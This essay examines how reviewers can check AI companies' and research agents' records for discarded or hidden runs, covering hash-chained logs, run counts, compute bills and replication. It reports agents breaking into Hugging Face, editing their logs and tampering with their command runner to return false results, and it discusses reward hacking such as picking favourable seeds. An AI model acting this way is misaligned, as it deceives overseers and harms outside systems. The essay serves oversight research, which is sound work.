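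A reviewer could rerun only the last step, in which the agent chooses which finished run to report. For the company whose agent tried 200 configurations to make a model less deceptive, the reviewer could draw random subsets of the validation questions, recalculate all 200 scores on each subset, and ask a fresh copy of the agent to choose again. No model would need retraining. Luo and colleagues' experiment with reversed test scores also repeated only the selection step.

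This lower-compute replay would need each model's answers to the validation questions, including those from the 199 unreported runs, so the run ledger would have to contain more detail than a single score per run. The replay would also miss part of the selection, because the agent used early scores to decide which configurations to try later, and the replay would leave those decisions unchanged.

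## What outside reviewers of AI companies can see, and how they could detect missing runs

Reviewers who want to read an agent's logs or replay its choices depend on what the company hands over. The most detailed public account of a company sharing such records is about a security incident, but its lessons also apply to research records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the researchers received and what they could not check.

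### What OpenAI gave the reviewers

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked from the agents' trace logs, which included raw reasoning, and from a copy of a message board. The agents had improvised this board inside Artifactory, the system they used to download software packages.

| Visit | Trace logs | Message-board entries | Estimated share of relevant activity in the logs |
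|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Not measured |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | 1.2 million | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | 1.2 million | A bit over 90% |

OpenAI agreed to seven questions and set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the logs dated from 7 July or later. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

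OpenAI could redact any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report except the review's broad scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and removed some figures, including details of the agents' budgets. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

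On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the earlier messages. The researchers saw one log from before that date and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from late June and early July. They also could not rule out that agents had altered the surviving messages, because agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that ran Artifactory by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board.

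Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected that a review isn't independent if the company can redact it and decide whether to invite the reviewers back. Wijk and colleagues concede that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

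### How the reviewers noticed that most logs were missing

OpenAI had picked the first 285 logs by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To test how complete this set was, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the log of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the researchers found the author of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then took about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and matched 25% of them to a log.

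For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym log from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. This produced 1,196 logs, some of which the researchers already had. They repeated the test on the larger set and identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages and, for 93, the exact action that wrote the message.

The test worked because one system stored the messages and another stored the logs, so an agent's messages remained even if its log was missing. One miss in 100 is good evidence, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. The test also could not detect an agent that joined the attack without using the board, because that agent would not have appeared in OpenAI's search or in the sample of messages. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also communicated elsewhere, but they think this was a small part of the total.

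Even with the logs, people could not read them all, because many were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. The researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attackers. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. The researchers saw no deliberate deception but are not confident they would have noticed it.

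### What reviewers of risk reports see

In most reviews, outsiders have worked mainly from documents. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low, and METR has reviewed several of them. For a pilot report, METR (2025) received drafts with and without redactions, and got more evidence in writing and in conversation. For a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and other materials. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists some of the evidence behind a third review, including five passages that the public could not see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

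A reviewer with such material can judge whether the company's argument is coherent and ask about experiments that look weak, but will find it difficult to ask about experiments that no document mentions.

Access has improved since the pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier reviews. Outside review is still not automatic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

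Reviewers who see more may not be able to show readers what they saw. In November 2026, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic's AI development is accelerating, drawing on interviews and internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" because of commercial sensitivity and the risk of showing others how to go faster. He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

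### What companies have promised and what laws require

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators should be able to examine models during training, report incidents and check whether the company follows its safety practices, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

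Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories only, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

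So far METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

These accounts of the pledges do not mention records of discarded runs. Employee-level tools probably include some of the company's experiment trackers, and METR's staff can ask colleagues about abandoned work, which is a large improvement over only reading a risk report. But an employee sees only the runs that someone logged, and a risk assessment team may have no reason to see every research project.

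Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House accord in September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and neither account specifies which records an auditor could open.

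Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. It is one of several state transparency bills that Anthropic backed, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If these audits only test whether a company follows its own safety plan, an auditor could finish one without examining any abandoned runs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for future legislation.

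The European Union already has stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand a general-purpose model's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access to source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

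The Act's list of required documentation covers training methods, key design choices and evaluation results, but not failed or abandoned runs. The Commission could probably use its power to request further information to obtain a run ledger, if it can explain why it needs one. The Commission can fine a company that supplies incomplete information up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers belong to a regulator, so they don't help a journal or an independent scientist.

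### Logs that the agent can't edit

None of these arrangements shows that the records a reviewer sees are complete. A reviewer can check that only against a second record, one that the person or program that produced the first could not easily change. METR had such a record in the message board.

The first precaution is to have the software around the agent write the log, as audit-trail software does in drug laboratories. This catches an agent that leaves out an embarrassing run or rewrites its history. Many agents in the OpenAI incident tried to rewrite their history. Some edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the logs METR read, which a different system had recorded.

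The agents did falsify part of the record another way, by tampering with the program that ran their commands so that it returned a false result or ran a different command from the one in the log. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 logs, over 7% of the total, in which an agent had done this successfully. All the cases they saw were obvious small tests, but they might have missed subtler ones. The log accurately recorded what the agent received, but not what had happened on the machine. To prevent this, a company should record commands and results on a machine that the agent can't control.

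Like an experiment tracker, automatic logging also misses any run made outside it.

### A chain of fingerprints

A company could also delete entries before a reviewer arrives. An append-only log with chained cryptographic hashes makes this detectable. Each hash is a short fingerprint computed from an entry's data and the hash before it.

In the invented ledger for the company that wants a less deceptive model, run 001 scored 70%, run 002 crashed and run 003 scored 82%. We can write each entry as the run number followed by the score, with 00 for the crash, which gives 170, 200 and 382. To compute a toy fingerprint, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the new entry, divide by 997 and keep the remainder.

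| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Run 001 (170) | 31 × 0 + 170 = 170 | 170 |
| Run 002 (200) | 31 × 170 + 200 = 5,470 | 485 |
| Run 003 (382) | 31 × 485 + 382 = 15,417 | 462 |

Suppose an outside reviewer received the final fingerprint, 462, on the day of run 003. The company later deletes run 001 and recalculates the chain. Run 002 now gives 200, and run 003 gives 31 × 200 + 382 = 6,582, which leaves a remainder of 600. Because 600 doesn't match 462, the reviewer knows that someone changed the log.

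The toy version is easy to cheat because another set of entries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the same fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a false log that matches a SHA-256 fingerprint. The outside party doesn't need to see the entries, but it could easily guess a short one, such as a score, by trying every possibility. The company should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

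The outside copy is essential because without it, the company could present the shortened chain ending in 600, and every calculation in it would be correct. If the company sends only one fingerprint, at the end of the project, it can choose which runs to include before it builds the chain. It should instead send one when each run starts and another when the run ends, so that the reviewer knows the run existed even if the company dislikes the result.

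The chain still can't reveal a run that nobody entered. Nor does it show that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

### Counting runs from outside

A separate evaluator, like the one in Anthropic's August study, can keep its own count of scored runs. If an outside organisation ran the evaluator and held the test questions, a company could not score a model without adding to that count. If the evaluator had counted 163 scored runs and the company's ledger listed 150, the ledger would be incomplete.

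The evaluator's count catches the omission that matters most when a company reports only the best of many runs, because the company had seen the test scores of the 13 missing runs. It misses runs that the company judged on its own validation questions and ideas that an agent dropped before scoring. In Anthropic's side experiment on jailbreaks, the evaluator's count would have covered only 38% of the proposed methods.

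Computing bills cover more of the work but are less precise. Suppose the ledger lists 200 training runs that each used 4 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), 800 GPU-hours in total, but the cloud provider billed the project for 1,000. The extra 200 hours are enough for 50 unlisted runs. If testing, idle machines and crashed jobs normally add 15–20%, they explain 120–160 of those hours. The reviewer should then ask about the other 40–80 hours, which are enough for 10 to 20 runs.

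The comparison has to cover a single project. In a company that uses 100,000 GPU-hours a month, all 200 runs would make up 0.8% of the bill, and nobody would notice if they were missing from the records. A bill also can't reveal selective analysis, because calculating ten more metrics from saved answers adds almost nothing to it. And a company can use a second account, or its own hardware, for which no outside provider sends a bill.

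A government could have a list of the largest training runs before they start. Anthropic (2023) proposed that developers register a model's specifications, computing infrastructure and planned completion date with their government before training. Reviewers could compare such a register with later claims, but it would not include small experiments.

Reviewers can also use two incomplete records to estimate how many runs are missing from both. Suppose the job scheduler lists 180 finished runs, the file store holds models from 150, and 135 appear in both. The scheduler lists 90% of the runs in the file store. If it also lists 90% of all finished runs, there were about 200. The two records together contain 195 different runs, so about five are missing from both. This estimate assumes that gaps in one record are unrelated to gaps in the other. It works if the gaps come from carelessness, but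 fails if someone deleted the same runs from both records.

### Asking for runs at random

A reviewer can also pick runs from the ledger at random and ask for their code, logs and results. If 10 of 200 listed runs have missing or altered files, a random sample of 30 has an 81% chance of including at least one of them. The company should have little time to respond, so that it can't recreate the files.

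These requests can show whether the runs on the list are real and intact, but not whether any are missing. To find missing runs, the reviewer has to work in the opposite direction, as METR did with the messages. They could pick jobs at random from the scheduler or the cloud bill and ask the company to find each one in the ledger. Employee-level access could make this much easier, because a reviewer who can open the scheduler can choose the sample instead of leaving that to the company.

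### Crashed jobs and false alarms

Developers can fairly object that honestly kept records also have gaps. Most of the logs METR received were missing some activity, partly because the agents' working environments had reset. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets alone removed 3–4% of what the agents did after they found the board. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B shows that large training runs also fail often. If 3% of jobs end without a final log entry for innocent reasons, a project with 2,000 runs will have about 60 gaps. A reviewer who treated every gap as a sign of concealment would accuse nearly every large project.

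Reviewers can also miss logs that are in the dataset. In its first search, METR traced three attack messages to their source, while OpenAI traced six, so half of the logs that OpenAI located had looked missing to METR.

Recording the start of each run helps, because a crashed run then leaves an unfinished entry instead of no entry. The reviewer can also compare the last recorded scores of the 60 crashed runs with those of other runs at the same stage. If crashes were unrelated to performance, about 30 of the 60 would be below the median score, and 45 or more would fall below it less than once in 10,000 times. Finding 45 below it would give the reviewer a good reason to read the crashed runs' logs first, but it wouldn't prove that someone had stopped bad runs and called them crashes, because unstable settings can cause both low scores and crashes.

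No check can rule out that a company ran an experiment on a machine reviewers don't know about. METR had to take OpenAI's word that its logs were unredacted, though METR saw no sign of redaction. Reviewers should ask someone responsible for the records to sign a statement that they are complete. Leaving out a run would then make the statement false, and an employee who knew about the run could expose it.

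## What full records cost, and the smaller records proposed instead

Storing the text of an agent's records costs almost nothing, but reading it is very expensive. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes HackBench, a set of 169 trace logs from AI research agents that average 1.12 million characters each.

### The price of storage

In Anthropic's August study, Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent logs. If those logs were as long as HackBench's and each character takes one byte, they total about 1.8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

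Trained models take up much more space. The study's agents tried roughly 150 methods on each of ten problems, which makes about 1,500 models. If each model had 2 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes per parameter, it would take up 4 gigabytes, and all 1,500 would take up 6 terabytes. Some had up to 7 billion parameters, so the total is higher, at about 11 terabytes based on each model's approximate size.

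Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* uses a rate of $0.026 per gigabyte per month in one worked example and $0.007 for Coldline, a cheaper storage class for data that customers rarely open. Amazon's rates are similar, according to Enterprise Storage Forum's *aws s3 pricing*.

| What the developer keeps | Size | Cost per year at $0.026 | Cost per year at $0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,601 trace logs | 1.8 GB | $0.56 | $0.15 |
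| 1,500 models of 2 billion parameters | 6 TB | $1,900 | $500 |
| 1,500 models at their approximate real sizes | 11 TB | $3,300 | $900 |

For comparison, Chen and colleagues put the cost of one agent's model calls at about $4 per hour. At that rate, running five agents for the full 48 hours on each of ten problems would have cost about $9,600, plus the computing for training.

The estimate leaves out datasets, other working files, and the models' answers to test questions. A reviewer would need those answers to replay the agent's final choice, but they take up little space. If each of the 1,500 models answered 800 questions in 1,000 characters each, the answers would add 1.2 gigabytes in total.

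If a company had 30,000 agents and each filled one log of average length every day, it would have about 12 terabytes of text after a year, which would cost around $320 a month to store at the higher rate. Many of the logs in the OpenAI break-in were millions of tokens long, but even at 20 megabytes per log, storing a year's logs would cost under $6,000 a month.

If each agent also trained one model of 2 billion parameters per day, storing a year's weights would take 44 petabytes and cost about $1.1 million a month, or $300,000 in Coldline. Assuming an hour on a graphics processor costs $4, a half-hour retraining run would cost $2, as much as storing the model for 19 months at the higher rate. It would usually be cheaper to keep weights only for the reported runs and their closest rivals, and to keep the code, data and seed for the rest. If a reviewer asks for a deleted model, the developer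 can retrain it, although the copy may differ slightly from the original.

### The price of reading

The median log in HackBench is about 1.06 million characters, or 180,000 words, long. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take one person 12 hours, a little longer than Le Noury's team spent on each patient's forms in Study 329. Reading all 1,601 logs from the August study would take about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that would cost $3 million. A reader can skim long stretches of terminal output but will need more time for the code.

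Reviewers would find nothing wrong in most of what they read in a full record. Li and colleagues built HackBench to test whether language models can find reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended work. The median log has 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. Some of the hacks are forms of selective reporting, such as submitting the best saved version of a model when the task required the final one.

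The logs come from two models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, working on 13 machine-learning tasks. In 41 logs, the agent had cheated on its own. In the other 128, Li and colleagues had a language model insert hacking commands and change the later output to match. Each monitor then read a full log and listed the commands it classified as hacks.

| Monitor | Share of hacks found | Share of flagged commands that were hacks |
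|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 37% |

These figures are averages over the logs. Naming the exact command is harder than saying whether a log contains cheating, so a journal that only needs a yes or no might get better results. But the figures could be too favourable. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the logs for natural hacks before people audited them, so any hack it missed never entered the benchmark. The inserted hacks may also be easier to spot if the altered output contains small inconsistencies.

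Every log in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor raises a false alarm on a log without one. If a monitor wrongly flagged one command in each of the 1,601 logs, and a person needed ten minutes to check each flag, the checking would take about 270 hours and cost $40,000, a small fraction of the cost of reading everything. If the monitor did as well as Claude Opus 5, it would still miss about a quarter of the hacks.

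A reviewer could instead read 30 logs chosen at random, which would take about 375 hours. If 2.4% of logs contain cheating, the rate that Chen and colleagues reported, the sample has only a 52% chance of including at least one of them. It makes more sense to use a monitor or the run ledger to choose which logs people read.

Preventing hacks takes fewer resources than either. In preliminary runs, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. The few kinds of hack they saw included picking favourable random seeds, so developers should at least forbid that in the prompt.

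### What an abandoned run can give away

A company has better reasons than storage costs for refusing to publish its logs. An agent's failed attempt to make a model more honest may use the same training code as the company's most capable models. Its log can name data suppliers and internal machines, contain passwords the agent found, or quote users' conversations from a training set. A log of a successful attack on the company's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack.

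Records of failed runs are also commercially valuable, because a competitor that knows which 199 configurations did not work can skip them. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) provides some evidence of this value. It describes a dataset built from the code histories of AI research projects, including abandoned ideas and experiments that the final papers omit. Lessons drawn from these histories helped leading models predict what researchers would do next in other projects, more than lessons from the papers alone did. Predicting a researcher's next step isn't the same as doing good research, but an AI company would reasonably hesitate to give its rivals such training material.

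Automated reading also puts confidentiality at risk, because a reviewer who pastes a log into a commercial chatbot shares it with a third company. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, explain that two medical journals, *JCI* and *JCI Insight*, forbid reviewers to use AI tools, largely to protect confidentiality. The journals also can't verify which kind of tool a reviewer used. Under such a rule, a reviewer would have to read the 180,000 words without AI. METR avoided the problem at OpenAI by using OpenAI's own model to read the logs, but then had to rely on a model from the company it was reviewing.

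Four arrangements would protect more of a company's secrets than publication, and each leaves some room for selective reporting.

| Arrangement | What outsiders see | Selective reporting it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading on the company's premises | Reviewers see the logs, and the public sees their conclusions | The company can leave runs out of what it shows, and readers can't check the reviewers' judgment |
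| Redacted records | Everything except the blacked-out passages | The company can hide a bad result by calling it a trade secret |
| A ledger without code | The number of runs, their scores and their fates | The company can report runs with faulty code or describe a failed run as a different experiment |
| Fingerprints now, files on request | Nothing until a reviewer asks | The company can omit runs from the start, or claim to have lost a file |

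Redaction is safest when someone other than the company decides what to black out, as the European Medicines Agency does for trial reports. Even then, each run's score and whether it was completed or abandoned should stay visible, because a result such as 74% accuracy rarely reveals how the company achieved it.

A ledger can also use code names for methods and leave out sensitive settings. The company that tried 200 configurations to make a model less deceptive could publish 200 lines such as "method 17, seed 3, 78% honest, discarded". Readers couldn't tell whether method 17 was a serious alternative or a near-copy of method 16, so a reviewer would still need to see the code behind a sample of these lines.

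Fingerprints are the cheapest of the four, but they discourage selective reporting only if refusing to hand over a file carries a penalty. For example, reviewers could simply count any file the company can't produce as an unfavourable result.

### Would complete logging change the research?

Researchers who know that outsiders will see every failure may try fewer risky ideas. Drug-company chemists had a similar worry about optional tests. This concern applies less to an AI agent, which has no career to protect and does no extra work when software keeps its log. The people directing the agent could still avoid an experiment because a failed safety test would look bad in court or in the press. Reviewers can reduce this pressure by treating many failed runs as normal.

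Another worry is that agents will learn to produce logs that look good. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) argues that authors will optimise for any machine-detectable sign of quality that reviewers use to allocate attention, and will put less effort into things that are harder to measure, such as better theory. She thinks authors could game any AI reviewer.

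An agent could easily game a ledger by adding near-copies of a configuration that works. Suppose 10 of the 200 configurations cut deceptive answers substantially, a success rate of 5%. Adding 100 near-copies of the best one, all of which also work, would raise the rate to 37%, and every line in the ledger would still be true. Hullman similarly argues that when a paper reports many alternative analyses of the same data, the share that agree with a claim is not the probability that the claim is true, because the analyses are not a random sample from any defined population. She cites a proposal that would raise the number of such checks in an economics paper from about 50 to roughly 7,000, and doubts that this would make the science more rigorous.

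Hullman distinguishes checking whether a paper is what it claims to be from judging its scientific value, and considers current AI systems well suited to the checking. A run ledger is most useful for this checking, and journals should not give papers credit for a high success rate or a neat log.

Developers should also keep reviewers' verdicts out of training. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that monitoring an agent's reasoning can catch hacks but becomes fragile when training optimises against the monitor. An agent rewarded for passing audits may learn to hide its cheating.

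### Short records of decisions

A short summary may protect readers better than complete logs if few people will read the logs. Trattner (2026) makes this case in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, published in *PLOS Biology*. Journals now ask authors whether they used AI but not which choices it influenced. Trattner wants researchers to keep a short record of those choices during the work so that others can check them.

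Such records hardly exist today. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* summarises a review of 547 environmental-science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which of its suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised.

*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a guide to questioning an AI system's contributions to research, lists what a minimal record should contain. An entry for the company with the 200 configurations might look like this (the details are invented).

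| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new training method cuts deceptive answers by a third |
| Intended use | Safety report on the next model |
| Checks | Scored the model twice; read 50 answers |
| Unresolved | Trained with only one seed |
| Decision and reason | Accept, because it had the best score of 200 configurations |
| Reviewer and date | A staff researcher, 3 March |

Anyone can read this in half a minute, and an outsider who sees "best score of 200 configurations" will know to expect a smaller effect. However, the researcher could truthfully have written "Accept, because it passed all checks", and the outsider would not know there had been a search. The person or agent who selects the result also writes the reason, so the record works better against carelessness than against someone with something to hide.

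The guide also asks researchers to record why they rejected a contribution, so that it isn't reintroduced later without anyone noticing. This gives a reviewer a partial list of abandoned ideas for very little extra work. The method suits a scientist who considers twenty suggestions from a chatbot, but an agent that makes thousands of choices overnight would have to write the entries itself, or a person would have to decide which choices matter enough to record.

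*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a somewhat longer record for important analyses, which would include the sequence of data-dependent choices that "materially affected the reported result". If the reported result is the best of 200 runs, the whole search materially affected it, so an honest record of this kind would have to give the number of runs and the spread of their scores.

A few teams have tried software for this kind of record-keeping. *TRACE* (2026) presents a prototype that records what a person asked an agent to do, what the agent chose, what someone checked, and who accepted the work. Work stays marked as unaccepted until someone accepts it. The developers have used the prototype to write their own proposal and shown it to social scientists in workshops, but this gives little evidence about whether it prevents selective reporting.

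*Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) gives a more telling example, a research project that had registered a test in advance, along with a rule to stop if the test failed. The test failed, and the rule stopped the work even though the people running it wanted to continue. The rule was only a few lines long, but because it was fixed beforehand, it constrained them in a way that a log written during the work could not. This is a single case, however, and the paper does not claim that its system makes research better.

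Some proposals keep the short record but add every attempt to it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) is about robots that run laboratory experiments, where each attempt uses up samples and instrument time. Its "minimum campaign record" includes failures, inconclusive results and retries. For each claim, it also requires the set of candidates the researchers chose from and the rule for independently confirming the choice. AI developers could adopt those last two items without the rest.

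### Testing the result again

Registering only the main test takes even less work. The developer commits to one claim, one test and a pass mark. The reviewer writes the test questions and keeps them secret until the developer has committed, to prevent the developer from trying the test privately first.

A fresh test of this kind is affordable for many claims. Suppose the company says that training cut its model's deceptive answers from 27% to 18%. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of that size at the usual 5% threshold, a reviewer needs about

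(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.27 × 0.73 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 0.09² ≈ 330

questions for each version of the model. Writing them might take a few days. Small improvements are much more expensive to confirm. If the real drop were only from 27% to 24%, the same formula gives about 3,300 questions.

The reviewer must also count submissions, because a company that submits 20 models and publishes the best score is using the fresh test to search again for a good result. The questions are no longer useful once the company has seen them.

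A fresh test shows how the submitted model behaves, but to learn whether the training method works, someone outside the company should train new models with it. The small models in the August study each took about 30 minutes to train, so training ten with different seeds would take five hours on one graphics processor. That would cost $20 at the rate assumed above, plus someone's time to set it up. The average score of the ten models would have none of the bias that comes from picking the best run, and the reviewer could obtain it without reading the logs of abandoned runs.

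Replication also has limits. The outside team needs the full method, which the company may want to keep secret, and almost nobody can afford to repeat the training of a very large model. A replication that copies the successful settings also won't show whether the method fails when a setting such as the learning rate is slightly different. If it does, the developer's discarded runs may be the only existing evidence.

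### Claims that need no run history

A machine-checked proof needs no list of failed attempts. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. If an agent fails 199 times and then produces a proof that passes, the failures do not make the theorem any less likely to be true, because no number of attempts can produce a valid proof of a false theorem.

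Unlike a reader of a proof, a reader of an experiment needs to know about the other attempts, because each extra try is another chance of a false success. If one result out of 200 is "significant", the reader needs to know about the other 199.

A person still has to confirm that the proof's formal statement means what the paper says and that the agent hasn't added an unproved assumption. An agent with thousands of tries might also hit a bug in the proof checker by chance, so it is worth running the proof through a second checker. The failed attempts matter again if the company claims that its system can usually prove theorems of this kind, because that is a claim about its success rate.

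Many mathematicians want to know more than whether a theorem is true. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that mathematics journals urgently need to require detailed disclosure of how authors used AI. His own disclosure takes one paragraph, which names the model and the tasks he gave it, such as finding examples and helping with the bibliography. A disclosure like this would help readers judge who deserves credit without requiring a trace log.

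| Claim | What can replace the abandoned runs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This theorem is true | A machine-checked proof | The formal statement may not match the one in the paper |
| This model rarely deceives users | A fresh test written and run by the reviewer | The questions may miss the situations that matter most |
| This training method reduces deception | Outside replication with several seeds and fresh questions | The method may work only with the settings the agent found |

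For the claim about the training method, a journal often can't ask for replication instead of records, because the model is too large for outsiders to train or the company won't share the method. A ledger of all the runs, with the code open to a few reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, would then be the next best evidence of how much of the reported improvement came from picking the best run.
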